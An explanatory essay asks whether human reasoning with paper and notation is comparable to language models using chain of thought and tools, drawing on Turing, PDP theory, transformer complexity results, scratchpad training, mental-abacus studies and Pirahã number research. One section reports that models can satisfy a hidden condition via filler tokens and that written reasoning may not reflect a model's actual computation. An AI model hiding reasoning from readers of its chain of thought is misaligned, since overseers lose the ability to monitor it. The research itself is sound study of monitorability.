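# Do notation and tools make human reasoning and language models comparable systems?

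## The question and its terms

People do most of their exact reasoning with outside help, writing sums on paper and leaving the longest calculations to machines. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also rely on outside help when they write out intermediate steps, run code and look things up. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy disagree about how similar the two practices are.

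Few people can multiply 74,829 by 6,153 in their heads. Most would use paper, multiplying 74,829 by each digit of 6,153, writing the four results in shifted rows and adding them up. A language model that can run Python code would more likely write `print(74829 * 6153)` and copy the output. Both methods give 460,422,837.

One argument is that a person using notation and a language model using tools are two instances of the same thing. Human brains and trained networks are both unreliable at long exact reasoning without aids, and both become reliable once they have external symbols to work with. Since nobody thinks less of a mathematician for using paper, the argument goes, nobody should think less of a model for using code, and people and models should be judged alike.

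Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a careful version of the argument in the 2026 essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*. Lampinen argues that formal reasoning doesn't come easily to people or models and that both do better with external symbols, but that finding a proof depends on intuition and an eye for patterns in both cases. The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols* reported that Lampinen had already made this case in 2025, after two companies' models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reportedly without using symbolic tools while solving the problems. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, goes further in *Tools Are All You Need*, a paper in the workshop volume *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, edited by Nerode and Liu (2024). Kautz holds,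 and means literally, that a language model with reasoning tools is "sufficient to create true artificial intelligence".

### How the systems work

A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules a programmer wrote, such as "carry the one". *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes it as layers of connected nodes, where each connection has a numerical weight. Each node multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result on. During training, an algorithm measures how far the output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, over millions or billions of examples.

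A classical symbol system, by contrast, applies exact rules to symbols according to their form, and does so identically every time. Examples include pocket calculators, formal logics and computer programs. A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with a classical symbol system, and Belle and Marcus's *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* defines the field by that combination. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which pairs a network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. The term is loose enough to cover a chatbot that passes a sum to Python, and researchers disagree about whether the network or the symbol system then deserves the credit.

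A language model is a neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "To be or not to", the token "be" gets a high probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. The network can take in only a limited length of text at one time, called its context window.

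A language model reads its own earlier output, so it can use that output as working space. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes, and then reads, before it answers. The quality of these steps affects the answer. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of such systems, describes a model that, without guidance, gave 299 × 89 as 26,911 instead of 26,611. When its prompt included a worked example of a step-by-step method, the model got that product and two others right.

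A network of this kind can only produce text, so it needs other software to use a tool. The model writes a tool call, which is text specifying an outside program to run. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, detects the call, runs the program and adds the result to the model's next input. The harness also stores the model's files and controls what goes into its context window.

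Kautz shows the whole sequence with a puzzle about three houses in a row, three owners and three pets. Alice lives with the cat, the dog does not live next door to the cat, and Charles lives somewhere to the right of Alice. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reasoned step by step and put Alice and the cat in the middle house, which means the dog must live next door to the cat. Kautz then told the model that it could write the word SOLVE followed by a formula in propositional logic, and GPT-4 translated the puzzle into such a formula. Kautz's small harness detected the word, converted the formula and passed it to a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true. The solver found a solution, the harness returned it to the model, and GPT-4 translated it into English: Alice and the cat in the first house, Charles and the bird in the second, Bob and the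 dog in the third.

Current harnesses do much more. In September 2026, *The Endless Exam*, a test in which models build mathematical objects, ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna through OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's Claude Code. The models had code execution, web search and up to two hours for each problem, and all three scored higher overall than they did without tools. The two harnesses have different built-in instructions and tool interfaces, so scores like these measure the model and harness together.

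### How well the premises hold up

A bare system is a human brain or a trained network working without external aids. An external representation is a mark or object outside the bare system that stands for something and can be read and changed. Digits on paper are a clear example. Chain of thought also fits the definition, though less obviously. The text is stored in the computer that runs the model, but it is outside the network's weights, and the network has to read it like any other text.

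The premise about people without notation and tools is fairly safe. Lampinen tried to teach volunteers some elementary group theory, a branch of algebra, and then tested whether they could work out its general rules from examples. In an essay, Lampinen reports that they performed near chance on the formal questions.

The premise needs more care for bare models. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to add two numbers and write only the answer, with 100 random pairs at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model without code execution fell well below full accuracy as the numbers grew. Multiplication is harder still. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, found that models multiplied very poorly with little or no written reasoning, and improved only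 when they could use between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. A model that writes out that much working is closer to a person with paper than to a bare model.

Those were mostly models from 2025, and newer ones are much better. In a comparison reported in *Sketchpad* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 of 220 problems right. The problems included sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers of up to 20 digits. "Unreliable" is too strong a word for that, but the three wrong answers were complete and looked just like the right ones, so a user would have had no warning. Unlike an exact rule, a high score on a sample does not guarantee a right answer for every input.

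The premise about aids also holds, but much depends on the kind of symbols. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) compared models trained to solve arithmetic problems through English steps, Python programs, or programs in Lean, a language for formal proofs. With English steps, accuracy fell from 69% on problems with two operations to 11% on problems with six. With Python or Lean, it never fell below 86%. The network can still make mistakes when it has an exact tool. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it added far more accurately than the other models, and its remaining mistakes came from failing to use the tool or miscopying the tool's answer.

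### Three senses of "comparable"

Even if both premises are true, the meaning of "judged alike" is still unclear, because "comparable" can mean at least three things. Two systems may perform equally well on the same tasks. They may be organised similarly, reaching their answers through similar parts and steps. Or they may have an equal claim to be called thinkers, so that anyone who says that one of them reasons or understands should say the same of the other.

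Two systems can perform equally well without being alike in other ways. Millière and Buckner recall a 1981 thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block about a machine now known as Blockhead, which stores all possible conversations in a database. When someone types a sentence, Blockhead looks it up and prints the matching reply. It converses as well as an intelligent person, but nothing in its workings resembles a person working out what to say, and hardly anyone would call it a thinker. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not Blockheads, because they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. The example still shows that equal scores alone don't establish any further similarity.

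Differences in organisation do appear in real models. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three. Its software splits a string of digits into groups of three from the left, and a leftover group of one or two digits at the end seems to disrupt the alignment. A person adding in columns has no reason to do better with 30 digits than with 29. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) reports another pattern in a small model, Qwen3.5-2B. When the model multiplied and got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. The model apparently tracks parity more reliably than the digit itself, although the other four models in the study showed the pattern only weakly or not at all in the tens column, and the study has not yet traced the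 mechanism.

Findings like these count against similarity at the level of individual steps. They mostly don't affect Lampinen's claim, which describes a coarser similarity between fallible pattern-finders that use exact symbols as a tool. The more serious challenge to this claim concerns how people think. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands one sentence can understand another with the same structure and familiar words, because thoughts are themselves built from parts according to rules. If so, people already have a classical symbol system in their heads, and paper merely assists it. Lampinen replies that people are less systematic than this suggests. Adults who are taught something new in experiments may follow the systematic pattern only 70 to 90% of the time.

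Kautz argues for comparability in the third sense. On this account, intelligence combines quick, effortless judgement, deliberate reasoning and consciousness. The network supplies the quick judgement, tools supply the deliberate reasoning, and a model's ability to comment on its own reasoning is some sign of consciousness. A sceptic can accept every result about accuracy and still deny that such comments are a sign of consciousness. The argument's two premises are about accuracy, so on their own they support at most the conclusion that the systems perform equally well. Any larger conclusion needs a further premise about how the systems work or what thinking is.

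### Engelbart's account and four questions

The study of how tools aid human reasoning is much older than language models. Head and Metaxa, in *Tools for Thought*, begin its history in computing with J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 proposal for a partnership between people and computers. Two years later, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a fuller theory in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, which listed four things that extend a person's abilities: artifacts, language, methodology and training. Engelbart called the human together with all four the H-LAM/T system, and attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole system. In *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, Engelbart wrote that a person's memory and powers of visualisation are too limited to solve most problems entirely in the mind, and that marks on paper partly make up for this. Philosophers now argue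 over a related point. Defenders of extended cognition hold that external things can be parts of a thinking process, while defenders of embedded cognition reply that thinking stays inside the organism and makes heavy use of external things.

The neural-network half of the question dates from the 1980s. Lampinen recounts that a chapter in the *Parallel Distributed Processing* books, which argued for modelling the mind with networks, proposed that people are good at recognizing patterns but poor at logic, and that they manage formal reasoning by writing symbols down and taking one easy step at a time.

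Engelbart also distinguished between processes that happen wholly inside the person, processes that an artifact carries out by itself, and composites of the two. This distinction and the argument's references to bare systems suggest four questions about any pairing of a person and a model.

To find out what the bare system can do, an experimenter has to take the aids away, and with commercial models it is hard to be sure they are gone. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but could not check what the companies' systems did behind the scenes, so they treated the scores as an upper bound on unaided ability.

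Aids differ in how much of the work they do. Paper is a passive medium that holds marks while the person does every multiplication and carry. A Python interpreter is an active tool because it carries out steps itself. The pair at the start of this section is therefore badly matched. It is better to compare paper with chain of thought, and Python with a pocket calculator.

**Who starts and steers its use?** Engelbart called the skill of using the right process at the right moment "executive capability", and treated it as a process in its own right. Someone writing a long memo, for example, has to decide when to plan, draft and revise. In the puzzle about the houses, Kautz supplied part of this skill by telling GPT-4 that a solver existed. When the model set up a different kind of logic problem wrongly, Kautz supplied the missing method. In the addition test, Gemini had no such help with the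 individual sums but usually wrote a short Python script anyway.

**What remains when the aid is gone?** Engelbart tested this crudely by tying a pencil to a brick, which made writing slower, larger and more tiring. He then wondered what kind of civilisation would have developed with no better instrument. Sometimes a good deal remains, because people can internalise an aid, meaning they learn to do in their heads what they first did with it. Lampinen thinks that networks can do this too, though both people and networks do it imperfectly. A person may improve simply by using the aid, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so running Python a thousand times will not make it better at multiplying without Python unless its developers train it further.

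## Long multiplication with written steps

Paper and chain of thought make a fair pair, because neither does any multiplying itself. Take 343 × 822, set out as schools teach it:

```
       343
     × 822
   -------
       686
     6,860
   274,400
   -------
   281,946
```

The top row begins with 2 × 3, which the person recalls is 6 and writes under the right-hand column. Then 2 × 4 gives 8, 2 × 3 gives 6, and the row reads 686. For the next row, the person multiplies by the 2 in the tens place, which gives the same digits followed by a zero. For the third row, the person multiplies by the 8 in the hundreds place, so the row ends in two zeros. First, 8 × 3 is 24, so the person writes 4 and carries 2. Next, 8 × 4 is 32, the carried 2 makes 34, and the person writes 4 and carries 3. Then 8 × 3 is 24, and the carried 3 makes 27. Adding up the columns takes a few small sums, the largest of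 which is 6 + 8 + 4 + 1 = 19.

At each step of multiplying 343 × 822 on paper, a person looks at a few digits, recognises a familiar combination and writes something down. They don't need to know anything about 343 × 822 as a whole. Between steps, they only have to remember the carried digit, and many people write that down too.

### The 1986 argument

The example comes from *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, the 1986 *Parallel Distributed Processing* chapter that Lampinen recalls. Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues used it to address a problem for their own theory, which modelled the mind as a network that settles into an interpretation of whatever is in front of it. One of their networks had 16 units and received a line drawing of a cube that people can see as facing left or right. Each unit stood for a guess about one corner, for instance that it was the lower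 left corner of the front face. Compatible guesses strengthened each other, and conflicting ones weakened each other. The network had 65,536 possible on-off states, but with weak input it almost always ended in one of two, which matched the two ways of seeing the cube.

That is a reasonable sketch of perception, but it is much harder to see how a system like this could do mathematics, where an answer that fits only most of the constraints is wrong.

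Rumelhart and colleagues argued that three abilities together let people reach logical conclusions "without being logical". People are good at matching patterns, so they quickly settle on an interpretation of what they see. They are also good at modelling the world, which lets them anticipate the results of an action, and at manipulating their surroundings, which includes making marks that stand for something. Few people, if any, can see the answer to 343 × 822 at a glance, but anyone who has learned the layout can see that a 6 goes below the 3 and the 2. Writing the 6 creates a new pattern on the page, and from that pattern the person can see what to do next.

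Written notation turns a problem that needs many ordered steps into a series of single recognitions, with the result of each step recorded on paper. The person can get a formally correct answer without any mental process that applies formal rules. The chapter calls this "real symbol processing" and suggests that it is the main kind of symbol processing people can do.

One objection is that people can also do sums without writing. Rumelhart and colleagues reply that people imagine doing them on paper, and that this skill derives from the written one. The origin of the layout is a harder problem, because the account explains how someone follows a method much better than how someone devises one. Rumelhart and colleagues concede that inventing a new notation may take a kind of abstract thinking that their account leaves out, and they say that most people get their notations from their culture,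 largely through school. They also call the whole proposal highly speculative.

### Turing's clerk

Fifty years earlier, the English mathematician Alan Turing had analysed the same activity in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). He wanted to define exactly which numbers a step-by-step method can produce, so he asked what a person does when calculating. The "computer" in his text is that person, as *Review of 'The Logic of Mind'* points out.

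Turing starts from squared paper like a child's arithmetic book and argues that a tape, a single line of squares, would do just as well. The clerk has a finite set of symbols, because with infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. The clerk can also take in only so many squares at a glance. Turing's example is that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. The clerk's next step depends on the symbols in view and on the clerk's "state of mind", of which there are also finitely many. In each step, the clerk changes a symbol or looks at a nearby square, and may also change state of mind. Turing then replaces each state of mind with a setting of a machine, producing what we now call a Turing machine.

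Paulson (2022), in *On Turing machines*, describes a Turing machine as a model of a man writing on paper at a desk. *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior* observes that Turing justified the definitions by saying that human memory is limited, yet the tape, which people usually describe as the machine's memory, is its only unlimited part. This puzzle supports Paulson's reading, because it disappears if the tape stands for the paper and the finite set of settings stands for the person. A Turing machine then models the person and the paper together, and its power depends on both, because the same settings could not multiply numbers of unlimited length without a tape to write on.

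The objection is that the states of mind are inside the clerk. The digits are on the paper, but the clerk has to know that a carry comes next. A follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that Turing has described a small rule-following system that uses a large notepad.

Turing partly answers this in a second version of his argument. In this version, the clerk does one step, writes a note explaining how to continue, then leaves and forgets the work. The note replaces the clerk's state of mind, and the note and the tape together determine what happens next. Turing also remarks that a clerk can avoid complicated states of mind by writing more symbols. So much of what the clerk would hold in mind can go on paper, but someone still has to read the note and act on it. Turing's analysis leaves open whether a brain does that by applying a rule or by recognising a pattern. The 1986 argument depends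 on the brain recognising a pattern, a claim that Turing's work neither supports nor undermines.

The forgetful clerk describes a language model well. A model's weights stay fixed while it works, so everything it carries from one step to the next is either in the text or something the network could recompute from the text.

### What written steps add to a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network built from a stack of layers. Each layer first updates the numbers that represent each token using the numbers for other tokens, a mechanism called attention, and then transforms the result. Qwen3-235B, an open model, has 94 layers and uses all of them whether the question is 2 × 3 or the product of two ten-digit numbers. Each layer processes every token in parallel, so the network can do an enormous amount of work in one pass, but only a fixed number of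 steps in sequence.

Written steps get around this limit. Each token the model writes becomes input to its first layer, so fifty tokens of working mean fifty passes in a row, and each pass can build on the ones before it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds in terms of standard classes of problems. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of simple logic gates and majority-vote gates can solve in a fixed number of stages, with the number of gates growing only polynomially with input length. L contains the problems that a program can solve with very little working memory, and P contains those it can solve in polynomial time. Computer scientists believe that P is much larger than TC⁰, although Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, still list this as an open question.

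| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | |
| About log *n* | Only problems in L | No known problem where this few steps help |
| About *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can recognise, and some more | Tracking a state through a long series of changes |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly P | Deciding whether two points in a network are connected |

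The proof of the positive results is close to Turing's picture. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each step of the machine. Whatever a Turing machine can do in *t*(*n*) steps, some transformer can therefore do with *t*(*n*) written tokens (TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*))).

The proof assumes that the network's internal numbers become slightly more precise as the text gets longer, and that attention is an idealised kind that picks out certain tokens and averages them equally. It also requires a small change to how standard transformers rescale their numbers. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, even with fixed precision, *T* written steps are enough to solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve. Kolaitis and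 Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with softmax attention, which real models use, can imitate any Turing machine given unlimited steps.

In theory, a transformer with wide enough layers can multiply long numbers without writing anything down. Multiplication is in TC⁰, by a standard result about circuits, and Kolaitis and Sengupta describe a proof that such a transformer can solve any problem in TC⁰ in one pass. The trouble that real models have with multiplication must therefore come at least partly from something other than the limits the theorems establish.

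The difficulty seems to lie mainly in learning. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their positive results show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) analyzed the inner workings of a model that had learned to multiply through a special training method. The model had learned the necessary connections between distant digits, and the study concluded that ordinary training does not push a network towards them.

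Writing out the steps makes multiplication easier to learn as well as to carry out. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the example of 7 × 26, which breaks down into products of single digits, multiplications by ten and additions. A learner that answers directly needs memory that grows with the square of the number of digits, while one that writes the steps needs about the same amount however long the numbers are. Schools teach a small times table and a procedure for multiplying longer numbers for much the same reason.

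The layout of the written steps also matters. According to *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026), a network with only 321 parameters can hold a complete rule for multiplying numbers of any length if the computation is suitably arranged. As Turing noted, a calculation never strictly needs two-dimensional paper. But columns put the digits that belong together next to each other, and a model that writes everything in one long line has to find them again each time.

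### Teaching a model to show its working

In the classic experiment, *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write the steps of school addition in a "scratchpad", a stretch of text between the question and the answer. For 29 + 57, the model writes one line for 9 + 7, with the digit 6 and a carry of 1, and another for 2 + 5 plus the carry, with the digits 86 and a carry of 0.

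The models ranged from 2 million to 1 billion parameters. Each scratchpad model trained on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits, with the steps written out, and a comparison group trained on the same kind of sums with answers only. Above a certain size, the scratchpad models could do these sums, but even the largest comparison model could not. On numbers of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, the comparison models failed completely, while the scratchpad models improved steadily with size.

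Harder tasks showed smaller gains. After training, a model evaluated simple polynomials correctly 31.8% of the time without a scratchpad and 50.7% with one. When another model predicted the output of short artificial Python programs, a scratchpad raised its accuracy from 20% to 41.5%. On programs written by people, after training on only 374 problems, the model did worse with the scratchpad, solving 5% of the test problems instead of 10%. Training on many more worked examples raised the scratchpad score to 26.6%, so a model has to learn to use written steps, much as a child does.

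Nye and colleagues also checked whether the scratchpad helped only because the worked examples contained more information to learn from. They took a model trained with the scratchpad and trained it further to answer directly, and it did no significantly better than a model that had never seen a scratchpad. In that experiment, the benefit came from writing out the steps while answering.

Those models are now old, but newer small ones show that a written step is useful when the model can do it reliably. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained a six-layer model to split a multiplication into parts. Asked for 983 × 43, the model wrote 983 as 900 + 80 + 3 and 43 as 40 + 3 and multiplied the parts correctly, but gave the total as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The format required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step, and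 under strict marking it got no multi-digit products right, though it could add two numbers almost perfectly. A running total would have kept each step within the model's abilities, which is why the school method has carries.

Some steps also take a person almost no effort. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) divides school multiplication into four skills for a model to learn separately. Two are familiar from school: multiplying two digits and adding a carry. The other two are picking out the digit at a given position in a number and attaching a new digit to the left end of a number. A person with paper does these by looking and writing, and would hardly count them as steps.

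Errors still build up in long written working. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a procedure that checks each step, keeps it if it passes and tries again if it doesn't. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes 100 products of single digits. By their formula, 100 steps are guaranteed a 95% chance of all being right only if fewer than about one in 1,950 of the steps that pass the check are wrong. Retrying more often makes the procedure less likely to get stuck, but it doesn't make the steps that pass more accurate. The same calculation applies to a person checking a page of sums.

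Liu and colleagues also gave eight reasoning models additions and multiplications of up to ten digits, with 32 attempts at each problem. Some models had similar accuracy on the first attempt but differed greatly in how many problems they solved at least once. This is probably because some models slip occasionally, while others cannot carry out the method on certain problems at all. A single test score would not show this difference.

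### How far the text resembles paper

Paper mainly helps a person remember. Someone without a pencil can still think about 343 × 822 for an hour, and will struggle mostly because they forget the intermediate results. For a transformer, the text serves as memory and also lets it take more steps, because a model that writes nothing stops after one pass.

This depends on the network's design. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews networks that feed their internal results back into themselves without writing any words. With the same number of rounds, such a network can carry out every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can. So chain of thought helps a model largely by supplying a loop, which human brains already have. This weakens the parallel with paper, because notation is only one way to supply the loop.

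Paper also allows erasing. A person can rub out a wrong digit or cross out a carry, while a model can only add to the end of its text. In principle, this restriction doesn't reduce what a model can compute. A Turing machine constantly overwrites its tape, and Merrill and Sabharwal showed how a transformer can simulate one without erasing anything. Their transformer records what the machine writes and which way it moves at each step, much as an accountant might add new entries to a ledger without erasing old ones. To find what a square now contains, the transformer adds up the moves to get the machine's position, finds the machine's last visit there and reads what the machine wrote.

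*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that written workspaces can become hard to use reliably over long sequences, and that nothing in a scratchpad checks whether one step follows from the last. If a model writes a wrong carry and then corrects it, both versions stay in the scratchpad.

It is also debatable whether the text is really external to the model. It fits the definition of an external representation, and experimenters often insert words into a model's working and let it continue from there. But a model uses the same stream of tokens for its replies and its notes, so there is no separate sheet of paper. Theorists often treat the model and its text as one system. Kolaitis and Sengupta, for example, list the number of intermediate tokens as a parameter of the transformer, alongside its number of layers.

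Rumelhart and colleagues had the same difficulty with people who talk themselves through a problem. They admitted that the line between internal and external is "subtle at best" when people produce the language themselves, but thought that talking this way did not differ much from writing something down. Chain of thought is probably closer to thinking aloud than to writing columns on squared paper. Calling it external is still defensible, but the label matters little because, as Turing's clerk shows, the combined system has the same power wherever one draws the line.

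### Whether the steps produce the answer

When a person does long multiplication on paper, the result depends on the written rows, so changing a digit in one of them changes the total. This is less certain with a language model, because it might compute the answer inside the network and write plausible steps that didn't produce it.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested models on multiplying four-digit numbers with no written working. One model, Qwen3.5-397B, got 90.6% right after seeing ten solved examples. Hardly anyone can look at 343 × 822 and see the answer, but a network like this one often can, so its written working for a problem of that size may be little more than a display.

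Text can help a language model even when it has nothing to do with the problem. Baherwani and colleagues put fixed filler, such as a list of animals or a run of numbers, between the question and the answer. Across 13 models and three tasks, many models improved, by up to 13 percentage points. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without losing accuracy on its main task. Copying out a list of animals does not help a person multiply. The cause of the models' improvement is unclear, but extra computation cannot fully explain it. In one multiplication test, the benefit remained when the filler had no access to the question, so the network could not have been using the filler to work on the question.

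Similar caution applies to a result from Liu and colleagues, who gave four DeepSeek models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. The models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time with nothing from the first in context, 57.2% with the first problem's answer in context, and 58.3% with its full working as well. Because the problems were unrelated, the first answer contained no information useful for solving the second. The instructions also differed between the conditions, which may explain some or all of the gain.

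Baherwani and colleagues cite Boppana and colleagues (2026), who could read a model's final answer from its internal activity long before the written reasoning revealed it. They also cite Korbak and colleagues (2025), who argue that written reasoning may be an unreliable record in simple cases, but that hard problems often require a model to write its reasoning out.

The structure of a transformer gives that argument some support. Fixed filler tokens let the network do more work in parallel but add no sequential steps, because the network could receive them all at once. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than the network has layers, some intermediate results have to pass through tokens the model chooses as it works. Those tokens need not be readable as arithmetic or be the ones that look like the important steps.

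## The mental abacus and steps done in the head

Taking an aid away and testing again is a direct way to find out what it contributes. People who have trained for years on an abacus often do nearly as well without it, because they calculate on an imagined one.

### An imagined abacus

The Japanese abacus, or soroban, has a column of beads for each digit. Each column has one bead worth five above a bar and four beads worth one each below it, and a bead counts when the user pushes it against the bar. To add 59 to 36, the user sets 3 in the tens column and 6 in the ones column. To add 50, the user pushes the five-bead in the tens column to the bar, which turns the 3 into an 8. The ones column has no room for 9 more, so the user adds ten and takes away one. The user pushes one more bead to the bar in the tens column, making 9, and moves one away from it in the ones column, leaving 5, so the beads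 show 95.

Students learn the mental abacus with real beads and then practise on a mental image of them. Children as young as ten have won international calculation contests this way, according to Barner, Alvarez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*. Rumelhart and colleagues claimed in 1986 that mental sums are imagined versions of written ones. The mental abacus is a good test of this kind of claim, because an imagined abacus should have the strengths and weaknesses of a picture.

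Frank and Barner (2012), in *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus*, studied trained children in India and concluded that they store the image of the abacus column by column, with each column a unit that has its own arrangement of beads. Users can hold only three or four columns in mind at once, which is about as many separate objects as people can picture at a time. A real soroban can show all nine digits of 123,456,789. Talking during a calculation severely disrupts untrained college students, but it affects abacus users less. Moving their hands disrupts abacus users much more, presumably because they learned the method with their fingers.

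Experts might just be unusual people, so Barner and colleagues ran a three-year randomised trial at a charitable school in Vadodara, India. The 204 children were five to seven years old at the start. Of these, 100 had three hours of abacus lessons a week, mainly on a physical abacus in the first year and with more mental work after that. The other 104 had the same amount of extra teaching from a standard mathematics series.

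By the end, the abacus group was 0.60 standard deviations ahead on the researchers' own arithmetic test. It had smaller leads of 0.24 and 0.13 on two standardised tests, and neither was clearly above zero, although the abacus group did improve more over the three years on the test with the 0.24 lead. By chance, the abacus group had started out ahead on two of the four mathematics tests. The analysis adjusted for this, but Barner and colleagues advise caution about the size of the gains until someone repeats the trial.

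The lessons did not noticeably improve the children's mental rotation, general reasoning or, by the end, spatial working memory (the ability to keep positions in mind for a short time). But children who began with better spatial memory gained more from the abacus, while those in the lower half did no better than the control group. So using an imagined abacus apparently depends on a capacity the child already has. The gains also began in the first year, before the children had done much work with the imagined abacus, which means imagining beads cannot explain all of them.

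### Number words as an aid to memory

Researchers can't take number words away from adults who know them, at least not for long. The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, offer another way to run the test, because their language has no number words. Frank, Everett and colleagues (*Number as a cognitive technology*, 2008) checked this by asking speakers to describe sets of spools of thread. When the experimenters started with one spool and added more, everyone used the word *hói* for one. When they started with ten and removed spools, some speakers used *hói* for as many as six, so it probably means something like "few".

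Fourteen adults then did matching tasks. In each, an experimenter set out some spools and the participant had to lay down the same number of balloons. When the spools were in an evenly spaced line on the table, participants got 54 of 56 trials right. When the experimenter hid the line behind a folder, they got 24 of 56. Nine of them also did the hardest task, in which the experimenter put the spools one at a time into an opaque cup, and they got 12 of 36.

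Frank and colleagues concluded that the Pirahã understand what an exact match is, and that number words are a "cognitive technology" for remembering exact quantities and comparing them across time and space. People can match a line of spools exactly by putting one balloon beside each spool, without knowing how many there are. But memory doesn't explain all the errors. Participants also got only 24 of 56 trials right when the spools stayed in view but the line stretched away from the participants, so that they could no longer pair each balloon with the spool in front of it.

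The evidence from this one small population is disputed. An earlier study by Peter Gordon found errors even in the simplest task. Frank and colleagues attributed these errors to Gordon's use of batteries, which could roll on an uneven surface. Another team later retested Pirahã speakers and again found that they could not consistently match more than three objects, even in plain view. If that team is right, number words do more than help people remember quantities.

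Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012) later tested people who do have number words. In *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, they gave the same tasks to 35 English speakers in Boston. The participants had to repeat a radio news broadcast aloud as they heard it, which made silent counting very hard. They still got 91% right with the line in view, but only 54% with the cup. Their errors with the cup grew in proportion to the number of spools, as the Pirahã speakers' errors had, which suggests that both groups were estimating. They got 84% right with the hidden line, much better than the Pirahã, and some said afterwards that they had remembered the spools in small groups or managed to count a little.

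Repeating the news is tiring, which might make people worse at any task. In a further experiment, Frank and colleagues therefore compared a verbal distraction, remembering a string of consonants, with a spatial one, remembering positions in a grid. They adjusted both for each participant until the two interfered equally with an unrelated search task. Participants then correctly reproduced the number of dots they had seen 72% of the time with the consonants and 86% with the grid, so some of the loss is specific to language.

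The timing mattered too. In a separate group of 15 people, accuracy fell to 66% when they repeated the news only while the spools went into the cup, but it was 87% when they repeated it only while laying out the balloons. Once people had a number word for the total, they could mostly remember it. Abacus users, who are less affected by talking, seem to keep exact numbers as imagined beads instead.

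A study of the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon, supports the link by comparing groups that differ less in culture. Tsimane' speakers who could count only to about 20 seemed to switch from exact matching to estimating when quantities exceeded their highest count, while those who could count past 40 kept matching exactly (reported in da Silva Sinha, 2026). In da Silva Sinha's new study, twelve speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language with exactly twenty number words, matched and subtracted quantities up to 20 about as well as twelve speakers of Brazilian Portuguese.

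### Taking away a model's written steps

A language model's counterpart to the mental abacus would be a network that has learned to answer without writing out a chain of thought. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) compared this to how people who know a concept thoroughly can go straight to a conclusion. In the paper's method, one network learned to imitate the internal activity of another that wrote out its steps. With GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, accuracy was 97% when multiplying two four-digit numbers but only 10% with five-digit numbers.

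A simpler method did much better. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, began with the same small model and trained it to write out long multiplication. For 12 × 34, it wrote 48 + 360 and then 408, with the digits of each number in reverse order. Then they deleted the first token of the working from the training examples and trained the model to produce the remaining working and the answer. They kept deleting tokens from the front of the working until only the question and the answer were left.

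| Digits in each number | With written steps | Trained on answers only | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

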